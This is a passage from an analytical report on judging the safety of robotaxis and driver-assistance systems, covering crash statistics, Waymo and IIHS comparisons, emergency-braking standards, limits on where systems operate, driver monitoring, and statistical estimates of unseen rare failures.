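Stopped vehicles are mostly a case of the first kind. The United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million vehicle miles in 2022, a figure Waymo cites in explaining its crash analysis. If 16 percent of those were crashes into a stopped vehicle, there was roughly one every 3.2 million miles, though the 16 percent share comes from 2004. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would cause such a crash about once in 270 years. The same driver might come up behind a stopped vehicle twice in every mile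 of city driving, and at that rate would hit fewer than one in six million of them.

Drivers rarely come upon a car standing in a motorway lane. The rates assumed earlier were one encounter every 50,000 miles and one driver in a thousand failing to brake. At those rates, each encounter would be thousands of times more dangerous than coming up behind a queue in town, but such crashes would make up only about 1 percent of all crashes.

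A scene can be common among road deaths and still be extremely rare per mile driven, as pedestrian deaths show. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* estimates that the US had 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. That rate implies that Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles, and that a pedestrian died away from an intersection about once every 630 million miles. The NTSB's Bruce Landsberg was using a share of deaths when he called the Tempe crash predictable, while Cruise's Kyle Vogt was apparently thinking of miles driven when he called the San Francisco crash extremely rare.

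A share of crashes is the better guide to what a maker should test first, because it shows where people get hurt, while a rate per mile is better for judging the total risk that a fleet adds to the roads. Neither measures how well a particular system handles a particular scene. That requires the number of times the system encountered the scene, including the times that ended safely, and companies seldom publish it.

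A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles per mile driven. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but there are two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Nationally, the 1.9 crashes per million miles correspond to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts every crash its cars are in should compare its rate with the second figure, because comparing it with the first would make its record look almost twice as bad.

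### What automated cars crashed into during testing

Early studies of automated cars on public roads found that many crashes involved a stopped vehicle, but that vehicle was often the automated car. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) classified 168 crashes reported to California's DMV from 2015 to 2019. In all of them, the car had been driving itself just before the crash or before the test driver took over. Rear-end collisions made up 62 percent. The automated car was standing still in 41 percent of the crashes and slowing down in another 10 percent. In the most characteristic sequence, the automated car stopped and a collision followed.

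Uber's records from before the Tempe crash show the same pattern. The driver behind is usually at fault in a rear-end crash, but the automated car may still have stopped without a good reason.

This history is weak evidence of how the software would have done alone, because it leaves out crashes that the software was about to cause and the test drivers behind the wheel prevented. Waymo reported 15 crashes per million miles and Cruise 67, against about 4.4 for ordinary passenger cars, but the companies' rates were misleading because California made them report even trivial damage.

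*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) instead examines disengagements, the moments when a test car's automation switches off or its driver takes over. It classifies California's reports from 2022 and 2023 by the part of the system that fell short. Prediction was the largest category at 24 percent, followed by planning at 21 percent, and perception and general system faults at 17 percent each. More disengagements therefore came from misjudging what other road users would do, as happened in Tempe and with the towed pickup in Phoenix, than from failing to perceive the surroundings correctly.

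These percentages may be misleading. Testers reused the same wording so often that only 4 percent of the reports had a distinct description. Drivers started 86 percent of the disengagements, sometimes only as a precaution. The categories also refer to stages in the software, not scenes on the road, so they cannot show whether the cars struggled with common or rare scenes. Khan and colleagues expected automated cars to crash in much the same scenarios as human drivers, but at different frequencies and in different roles, such as being the front car in a rear-end collision.

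### The IIHS study of driverless crashes

The most useful independent comparison came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US car insurers fund. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to make two different sets of records comparable. The records of human drivers' crashes came from state databases of police reports, and those of driverless crashes came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. In those years, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off. They then read the descriptions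 of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but generally not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

Only 22 percent passed this test. Waymo cars were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

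The researchers may have misjudged which crashes a reasonable person would report, but probably not often enough to explain the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes over that distance. To match that rate, the researchers would have had to wrongly reject 139 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they accepted. It is more likely that they wrongly accepted some, since people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries.

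The breakdown by crash type is more relevant to stopped vehicles. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. They had 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. They were rarely the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited service in Austin in 2024, so the sample there was small and could easily mislead. For example, if human drivers would average two crashes over a given distance, a fleet that was truly 68 percent safer would still have two or more about 14 percent of the time. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weaker result in San Francisco might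 reflect inconsistent police reporting.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the cars are safer than a good driver, though a sober and attentive driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average to match Waymo's rate. Waymo has compared its cars with such a driver in simulated conflicts, but says nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

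TechSpot also reports that a higher share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. That seems surprising, since lidar and radar do not need daylight. But because this figure is a share of crashes, not a crash rate, it could mean that the cars drive worse at night, that they do more of their driving at night than people do, or that they have prevented more of the daytime crashes.

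Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*. An empty car has no passengers to hurt, so the injury figures would also be somewhat lower even if Waymo's cars drove no better than people.

### Waymo's own count

Waymo publishes a running comparison that covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. They were also in 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. The airbag difference is harder to attribute to empty cars, because airbag deployment depends much less than injuries do on how many people are on board.

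Waymo breaks the injury crashes down by type. The table gives the main ones.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
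| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The second row shows how a share can mislead. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Yet Waymo's cars have about half as many of these collisions per mile as expected of human drivers. Their share is high because other types of crash have fallen further. Waymo's table doesn't show who hit whom, but the IIHS results suggest that the other driver usually hit the Waymo car.

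Waymo chose its own benchmark, which is hard to check. The human drivers in it have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, nearly as many as the 4.06 police-reported crashes of every severity in the IIHS study. Waymo explains the high figure by saying that the benchmark leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and includes an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Each choice is defensible, and Waymo used methods it had published in peer-reviewed journals and released the data. Without the allowance, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower.

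The later figures are also better for the two cities where the IIHS results were weak. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. In San Francisco the reduction was 90 percent, the largest in any Waymo city. These figures don't prove the IIHS results wrong, because they count injury crashes rather than police-reportable ones. But people are less likely to leave an injury crash unreported, so the San Francisco figure fits the suggestion that reporting habits distorted the IIHS result there. The small sample is enough to explain the IIHS result in Austin.

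### What low rates imply about common scenes

Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in 50 million miles, so any scene that always ended in such a crash must have come up less than once every 780,000 miles. Stopped cars, turning traffic and pedestrians come up far more often than that on city streets. The cars must therefore handle nearly all of these encounters without a serious collision, as we would expect of a mature system if the rare-combination view is right.

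However, the rates don't prove that the remaining failures are rare combinations. Suppose a car encountered two stopped vehicles a mile and hit one in every ten million, for reasons unrelated to the scene. It would have about ten such crashes in 50 million miles, the same total as if ten unusual scenes had each caused one crash. Someone would have to examine the crashes individually to tell these two cases apart. Even that might reveal little about the software, since other road users seem to have caused most of the crashes.

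A low average crash rate can also hide a complete failure in a rare scene, as in Mobileye's example of the fallen motorcyclist. If the cars crashed every time they met a scene that occurs once in ten million miles, those crashes would add only 0.1 to a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. A low average could easily have hidden the fault in Waymo's handling of the towed pickup.

Crash rates also leave out failures that hurt nobody. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes, both foreseeable scenes, but no injuries were reported, so these failures hardly affect the figures above. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles and not by overreactions to "a single viral video". He is right if the question is whether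 the fleet makes the roads safer overall, but a good overall rate does not justify leaving a known fault in place.

The results also do not extend far beyond the places where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had pointed out that the data cover only pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the cars would handle coming upon a stationary car at 70 mph. Deaths are too few to compare reliably, since even a fleet with the national average death rate would be expected to have only about three in 271 million miles.

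In 2020, IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* forecast that better perception and freedom from drowsiness or drunkenness would prevent only about a third of crashes, and that avoiding the rest would depend on what companies programmed the cars to prioritise. Waymo's 68 percent reduction is about double the predicted third. The comparison is loose, because the forecast was not about a single city fleet, but it suggests that cautious driving matters as well as good sensors. Cautious driving can also prevent some crashes in scenes the car's training never covered.

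Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* that automated vehicles also fail in routine driving. They cite a finding that more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They take this to contradict the belief that testing should focus mainly on rare edge cases.

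The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so most crashes would too, even if unusual conditions were much more dangerous per mile. An ordinary road in clear weather can also contain a rare combination, as it did in the case of the towed pickup. And if another driver runs into a stopped automated car, the crash may be routine without being a software failure.

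Their own experiment is more persuasive. They ran Autoware Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, through 14 common scenarios that represent 71.5 percent of urban crashes, and it failed at least six. They had given the software the true positions of surrounding objects, so sensor errors can't explain the failures. In simulated traffic, it crashed about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Each developer therefore has to demonstrate that its own system can handle common scenes, because Waymo's record doesn't show that other developers' systems can.

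That applies even more to driver-assistance systems, which account for most of the stopped-vehicle crashes. Waymo's cars use lidar and have no driver, whereas Autopilot and BlueCruise depend on a person who, as IIHS notes, may tire of supervising or trust the system too much. A low crash rate for Waymo doesn't show that those systems brake well for a stopped vehicle, and it doesn't weaken the evidence from manuals, track tests and Ford's 62 mph rule that they often did not. To calculate a comparable rate, outsiders would need the miles driven with each system on and a complete count of its crashes, which neither Tesla nor Ford collected.

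## Assurance if the failures are common scenes: tests and limits on use

A manufacturer can describe a stopped car, a crossing truck or a closed lane in advance, and so can prepare for it. The manufacturer can make the system handle the scene, keep the system from operating where the scene would be dangerous, or make sure a driver is watching. Each remedy needs its own evidence, because a good result in a braking test doesn't show that the driver is watching.

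### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. For a known hazardous scenario, the developer has to estimate the risk, reduce it to an acceptable level and test whether the reduction worked. The developer also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, treating any it finds as known, until there is good reason to think the remaining risk is low.

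A limitation that the maker has documented is therefore a known hazard, even if drivers rarely encounter it. Ford's engineers, for example, chose the speed above which cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, and Tesla printed a warning about such vehicles. The standard lets a developer accept a known hazard that is rare or mild enough, but the developer has to produce an estimate of the risk, not just call the scene an edge case.

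A warning in the manual is not enough, because ISO 21448 requires developers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking away. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is harder to classify as known or unknown, because by the autumn of 2026 Waymo knew about this category of scene but not how the cones would be arranged at the next closure.

### Making the car brake

The main US example of the first remedy is FMVSS 127, a federal standard for emergency braking in new cars and light trucks, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. Before that, the US had only voluntary tests. NCAP, NHTSA's programme for rating new cars, and its counterparts at IIHS and Euro NCAP all tested braking for a stopped car, but at modest speeds.

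| Test or standard | Highest speed towards a stopped car |
|---|---|
| NCAP | 25 mph for braking, 45 mph for warnings |
| IIHS | 25 mph, raised to 43 mph in April 2025 |
| Euro NCAP, emergency braking | 50 mph |
| Euro NCAP, cruise control (2025 protocol) | 81 mph |
| FMVSS 127, full avoidance | 50 mph if the driver does not brake, 62 mph if the driver brakes too little |
| FMVSS 127, brakes must activate | 90 mph |

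The Mustang Mach-E did well in the emergency-braking tests of all three rating programmes, according to the NTSB, but two Mach-Es hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph.

Testing automatic emergency braking at 25 mph left out most fatal rear-end crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives the speed limits where cars and light trucks rear-ended other vehicles in 2019. Only about 1 percent of the fatal crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or lower, and about two-thirds happened on roads with limits of 55 mph or more. Only a quarter of the crashes that caused injuries but no deaths were on those faster roads. Speed limits are a rough guide to actual speeds, but the old tests evidently suited nonfatal injury crashes better than fatal ones.

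NHTSA's proposal for FMVSS 127 required a car to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 50 mph on its own, and up to 62 mph if the test driver also braked. The agency's list of changes made before the final rule does not include these speeds. Summaries of the rule usually give only the 62 mph figure, but the difference matters for the Ford crashes because neither driver braked.

The NTSB compared both crashes with the standard, which would have required a car travelling at over 70 mph to activate its brakes but not to slow by any set amount. It therefore called the benefit speculative. A car that braked hard only for the last tenth of a second would arguably comply, and would lose about 2 mph. For San Antonio, the NTSB's more hopeful estimate was an impact at about 39 mph, assuming that braking began at the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph. A car whose automatic braking can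 stop it from 50 mph at most has to start braking about 30 metres away. If it started braking at the same distance at 74 mph, it would hit the Honda at roughly 55 mph.

The standard would have made more difference in Philadelphia if the Ford had kept to the 45 mph limit. The NTSB concluded that the standard would then have required the car to avoid the Elantra completely, which would have saved both men.

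That conclusion depends on whether the requirement holds at night. The NTSB wrote that it does, with headlights on low beam. But NHTSA's summary of the rule specifies dark tests only for pedestrians, and says emergency braking must work only in the conditions of the track tests. If NHTSA tests with a stopped car only by day, a car could comply and still fail to brake for one at night. About 43 percent of the fatal rear-end crashes happened in the dark.

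The standard's tests don't include crossing vehicles. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines emergency braking to cover any vehicle, person or object the car is about to hit. But the duty to avoid another vehicle applies to a "lead vehicle". *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that this means one ahead of the car in the same lane and facing the same way. A car could therefore meet the standard and still drive under the trailer at Williston. The diagonal fire truck at Culver City doesn't match the test vehicle either. Testers can stage a crossing, as carmakers did in 2011, and Euro NCAP has included crossing cars in its braking tests since 2023.

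FMVSS 127 also does not cover cruise control. A carmaker could comply even if its cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles at highway speed, as Ford's did not, and rely on emergency braking at the last moment. Euro NCAP does test how cruise control responds to a stationary car, but carmakers are free to ignore its ratings.

### The compliance date

Most manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years. In the announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Despite the announcement's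 title, the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the extension.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, partly because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers this year met their voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles. Both facts show that manufacturers can fit the equipment, but not that it works at 60 mph.

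NHTSA's new test results are better evidence, although they seem to conflict with its earlier ones. In 2024 it reported that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided hitting the car ahead, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. It expected most cars to need only new software, and about 5 percent to need a second sensor. Both findings can be true, because a car that usually stops in time may still fail too often to meet a rule that allows no contact.

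NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year. At that rate, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 700 more deaths, or fewer if many makers comply early. NHTSA (2025) had already postponed tougher braking tests in its ratings programme from the 2026 model year to 2027, so buyers have also had to wait for better information. If emergency braking can't yet cope with a stopped car at highway speed, makers have more reason to limit the speeds at which driver-assistance systems can be used in the meantime.

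### What a pass proves

Engineers who know the speed, target and lighting of a test can tune a car to pass it and improve little else. FMVSS 127 makes this harder because it covers a range of speeds and requires the brakes to activate even at speeds that NHTSA does not test. But it also specifies the target's size, appearance and radar echo so that every laboratory gets the same result, which means makers know in advance what their sensors will detect. A convincing set of tests would add vehicles the engineers had not tuned for, including trailers, fire trucks and cars without lights.

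Passing a test at low speed also proves little about performance at high speed. With very hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 25 mph and 53 metres from 72 mph, plus a few metres while the brakes build up force. A system that didn't recognise a stopped car until it was 15 metres away could therefore pass a test at 25 mph, but at 72 mph it would hit the car at more than 60 mph. A pass at high speed is better evidence about low speed, because a system that recognises a car early enough at high speed will usually have time to spare at low speed.

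The number of runs matters too. If each run fails independently with probability *q*, a system passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A system that failed 45 percent of the time would still pass five in a row about once in 20 attempts. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 consecutive passes. That is feasible on a test track for a single common scene, but the runs have to vary in speed, light and target, because 300 repeats of one approach would mainly show that the car behaves consistently in that approach.

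Crash records are evidence against both objections. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited 2017 IIHS research in which cars with both collision warning and automatic braking had 50 percent fewer rear-end crashes. At the time, US braking tests with a stopped car went no higher than 25 mph, so cars built for undemanding tests still avoided many crashes in traffic. This supports testing common scenes, although it doesn't show that the same cars would have stopped at 70 mph.

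### Stricter braking and false braking

Carmakers' main objection to FMVSS 127 is that meeting it will make cars brake when they shouldn't. In a petition quoted in Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024), their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, predicted a significant rise in false braking, and new rear-end collisions because drivers behind would not expect the car in front to brake. The concern is reasonable because detections are less certain at long range, which is also why Ford's concern about its cruise control is reasonable.

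The standard includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. NHTSA kept the main requirements when it answered the petitions in November 2024, and the Alliance sued the following January. The court has had the case on hold since February 2025.

Two tests cannot represent all the signs, bridges and shadows on a highway. A car could pass both and still brake for a shadow, as many Teslas did. NHTSA's investigation of those Teslas found no collisions, but that is only partly reassuring because they mostly braked gently. Emergency braking can be about three times as hard, which leaves the driver behind much less room to stop.

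Carmakers could settle much of the question of false braking by running new software in customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes, recording each time it would have braked, and checking the recordings for a real obstacle. Millions of miles of ordinary driving would give a far better estimate of false braking than a steel-plate test. NHTSA is now asking for performance data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. If the industry's figures confirm its prediction, NHTSA will have to weigh those risks against the crashes that earlier braking prevents.

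### Keeping the system off where it fails

A maker that can't yet fix a known limitation can restrict where and how fast the system operates. This needs no advance in perception and can take effect at once, as when Waymo took its cars off freeways. The drawback is commercial, because a driver-assistance system that switches off on half of someone's commute is less useful and hard to sell. The maker can lift the limit when the system improves.

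The car must be able to detect when it has reached a limit on its use. A rule against using the system near a stopped car would be useless, because the weakness is that the car fails to detect one. The maker has to base the limit on something the car can measure, such as the type of road, the speed or the light, and exclude the conditions in which a stopped car would be too hard to detect.

Ford's practice shows how partial such limits can be. The NTSB praised the company for confining hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways. But the version that requires hands on the wheel worked on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph, far above any speed at which FMVSS 127 requires emergency braking to work. Hands-free driving also stayed on through roadworks unless lanes closed or became too narrow. In Philadelphia, the Ford's map still had the permanent 55 mph limit, although roadside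 signs showed 45.

To show that a limit works, a maker could drive cars repeatedly across its edges, including temporary ones such as roadworks, and record whether the system switches off in time. Logs from customers' cars should then contain almost no use beyond the limit. The maker would still have to show that the system is safe within the limit, because even perfect compliance would prove only that the system stays within it.

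### Keeping the driver watching

If a driver-assistance system relies on the driver to cover a known limitation, the maker's safety case must include evidence that drivers respond in time. Euro NCAP gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers after three seconds of looking away, whereas Ford's system waited five. The cars must also warn when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. Only two full seconds of looking at the road reset that count, whereas a brief glance at the road reset Ford's.

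The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the Euro NCAP limit. Another warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's driver had already received two in those 30 seconds. Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators recreated the Philadelphia driver's position, Ford's camera consistently classified someone staring at a phone held there as watching the road.

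Better cameras may not be enough to keep drivers attentive. Homendy described a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the pattern of a system's warnings and fitted other activities into the gaps. IIHS also found that Nissans and BMWs with partial automation had no lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The cars were 2013 to 2019 models, so the result may not hold for newer systems. Makers still lack good evidence that adding automated steering to automatic braking makes a car safer.

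A test of how well drivers work as a safeguard would have to involve ordinary owners who had used the system for weeks, since trust grows with use. Testers could place a soft dummy car in the lane on a closed road and count how many drivers braked in time. The manufacturer could then combine that result with the system's own failure rate. If the system missed one stopped vehicle in ten and one driver in a hundred failed to respond, both would fail in one encounter in 1,000, provided the two failures were independent. They may not be, because darkness makes a stopped car harder for both the driver and the camera to see.

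### What UN and European rules require

European law is stricter than US law about monitoring drivers. The EU has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, according to the NTSB. All new cars there must also have a recorder that logs what their safety systems did in the 30 seconds before a crash. The US has no such requirement for driver-assistance data, and the module in the Philadelphia Ford saved two seconds of data.

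Europe's emergency braking rules are less strict than FMVSS 127 will be. UN Regulation No. 152, which the EU applies to cars, sets braking requirements only up to 60 km/h (37 mph). Homendy called European regulators "well ahead" on safety ratings, where that claim is easier to defend.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive on motorways without constant supervision (SAE Level 3). It requires them to cause no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. A 2022 EU regulation similarly requires driverless systems to handle reasonably foreseeable critical situations within their operating limits. Neither test depends on how often a situation occurs per mile.

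Guidance in Regulation No. 157 uses a model of a competent and careful driver to judge what is preventable. This driver needs a little over a second to recognise a danger and start braking hard. The regulation did not cover Tesla's Autopilot or Cruise's robotaxis, but the model can be used to roughly assess their crashes. At Culver City, the fire truck was about 35 metres away three seconds before impact, and such a driver would have stopped within about 17 metres.

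Whether the Cruise car's first impact in San Francisco was preventable is harder to judge, because it depends on which moment counts as the start of the danger. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, too late for the model driver even to begin braking. But the Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and a careful driver who reacted to that collision could have stopped in about 2.3 seconds.

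## Assurance if the failures are rare combinations

Track tests can only cover scenes that someone has thought of. If a system fails mainly in unforeseen combinations, its maker has to estimate how much danger remains in them and protect people when one occurs.

### A billion test miles

Fixing failures one at a time can work very well or hardly at all, depending on how many kinds there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary systems that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Engineers test both for a billion miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

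Each system has about 1,000 surprises during the test. In the first system, each kind of surprise turns up about ten times, so the engineers can find and fix nearly all of them. In the second, each kind has a 1 percent chance of turning up, so they find about 1,000 of the 100,000. Fixing those removes 1 percent of the risk, and the average distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

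More driving would improve the second system very slowly. Halving its risk would take about 69 billion miles, or 190 years for a fleet driving a million miles a day. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a simple "drive/fail/fix" process may never make such a system acceptably safe.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, accept that testers can always find a new type of scenario. To decide when to stop, they model testing as drawing balls from an urn until every colour has appeared. On that model, testers would need about 520 million miles on average to see every kind of surprise in Koopman's first system, and about 1.2 trillion for the second, more than a third of what Americans drive in a year. But testers have to assume how rare the rarest kind is, and the two sides disagree about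 that.

### A system with both sorts of failure

A real system probably has failures of both sorts. Suppose half the risk comes from 50 of the more frequent kinds and half from 50,000 of the very rare ones. The table compares this mixed system with Koopman's two systems after a billion test miles, assuming every fix works.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
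| Different kinds among them | 100 | about 995 | about 550 |
| Kinds that came up only once | almost none | about 990 | about 495 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million | 2.02 million |

Fixing the mixed system doubles the distance between surprises, but after that the distance barely increases. Another billion miles of testing would raise it only to about 2.04 million miles.

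Both sides of the dispute could be right about this system. A critic could point out that half of the 1,000 incidents are repeats of 50 faults that the maker should have fixed, and a defender could reply that about 90 percent of the kinds of incident happened only once. The first billion miles of testing would be very useful, which supports the critic, but each later billion would be much less useful, which supports the defender.

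### Estimating the share nobody has seen

The number of kinds that came up only once also indicates how much risk remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, is

unseen share ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of surprises on record and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appear in the record exactly once. To see why it works, take one surprise out of the record at random. If its kind appears nowhere else, it would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the record. The share of such surprises is therefore a fair guide to the chance that the next one will be new.

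For the system with 100,000 kinds, the estimate is 990/1,000, or 99 percent. It is close to zero for the system with 100 kinds and about 50 percent for the mixed one. Multiplying the estimate by the original rate of surprises gives the rate that would remain after the engineers fixed everything on record. Incident records could therefore be used to test the dispute without listing the scenes that have not happened yet.

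Other fields already use the method this way. Ecologists use it to estimate the probability that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to software testing, treating each distinct behaviour of a program as a species. The estimates were reasonably accurate over a total of 8.2 months of automatic testing on six programs, even though the testing tool chose new inputs based on earlier ones. Celin used biologists' estimators in a thesis on how completely a database covers the classes of scenario an automated vehicle may meet.

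Driving records are much smaller than software tests, so the estimate is less certain. Even if none of 20 surprises is a one-off, the unseen share could still be about 14 percent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every distribution, so users have to assume something about how rare the rare kinds are.

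Fixing faults also distorts the record. If engineers fix each fault after it first appears, no fault appears twice, and the estimate comes out at 100 percent even if the system has few faults. The method needs a period in which the software doesn't change, or a way to replay old recordings through a single version.

While the software is changing, the rate of new surprises is a better guide. Koopman's post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) borrows this measure from software engineers, who have long decided when to release a program by watching the rate of newly found bugs fall. If engineers fixed each kind of surprise as soon as it appeared, the system with 100 kinds would have 63 percent fewer surprises per mile after 100 million miles, while the rate for the system with 100,000 kinds would have fallen by only 0.1 percent. Koopman counts only surprises that reveal gaps in the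 engineers' knowledge, not ordinary bugs, where they knew what the car should do but failed to build it.

New surroundings can also keep producing surprises. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep encountering unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 cities. Either a long tail in the old cities or a short list of faults in each new one would produce that pattern.

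### How grouping changes the answer

The Good–Turing estimate depends on what counts as one kind of incident. The Waymo incidents described earlier include 24 entries into closed lanes, 12 citations for passing school buses, one encounter with a towed pickup and one collision after an officer's signals. If those are four kinds, 2 of the 38 incidents are one-offs, and the estimated unseen share is about 5 percent. That share approaches 100 percent if every closure and every bus stop counts as its own kind.

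This sample is too selective for either figure to describe Waymo's cars, since repeated failures are more likely to lead to a recall. It also separately counts each car that drove into the same closure, which makes the failures look more repetitive than they were. The two collisions with the pickup count as one encounter here to avoid the same exaggeration.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows how much grouping affects coverage in a larger sample, 1,104 hours of simulated driving cut into 113,767 segments. The segments covered over 90 percent of the possible classes when the researchers classified them only by features relevant to pedestrians, but 26 percent when they used every feature, which left 3,702 classes unseen. This measure gives every class equal weight, however rare, so the unseen classes may account for very little driving.

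Merging different kinds of situation into one category can hide gaps in the data. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the Good–Turing idea from situations with no examples to situations with too few, and show that merging situations gives only a lower bound on the share of cases that fall in those with too little data. A maker that files every failure under "stopped vehicle" will therefore conclude that it has seen nearly everything. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) points out that labels chosen in advance also cannot reveal a kind of scene that the experts who chose them had not imagined.

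A sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if one fix would prevent both. Outsiders cannot easily apply this rule, but the maker can, and later events show whether it grouped the failures correctly. Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after its June 2026 update, so either the closures were more than one kind of problem or the fix was poor.

### The curse of rarity and targeted simulation

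Koopman's calculation assumes that engineers can fix anything they have seen. Liu and Feng doubt that, because dangerous events are so rare among so many variables that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They call this the "curse of rarity". It has little to do with how many kinds of dangerous event there are, and in the 2024 version of their paper they argue that the shape of the tail is not essential.

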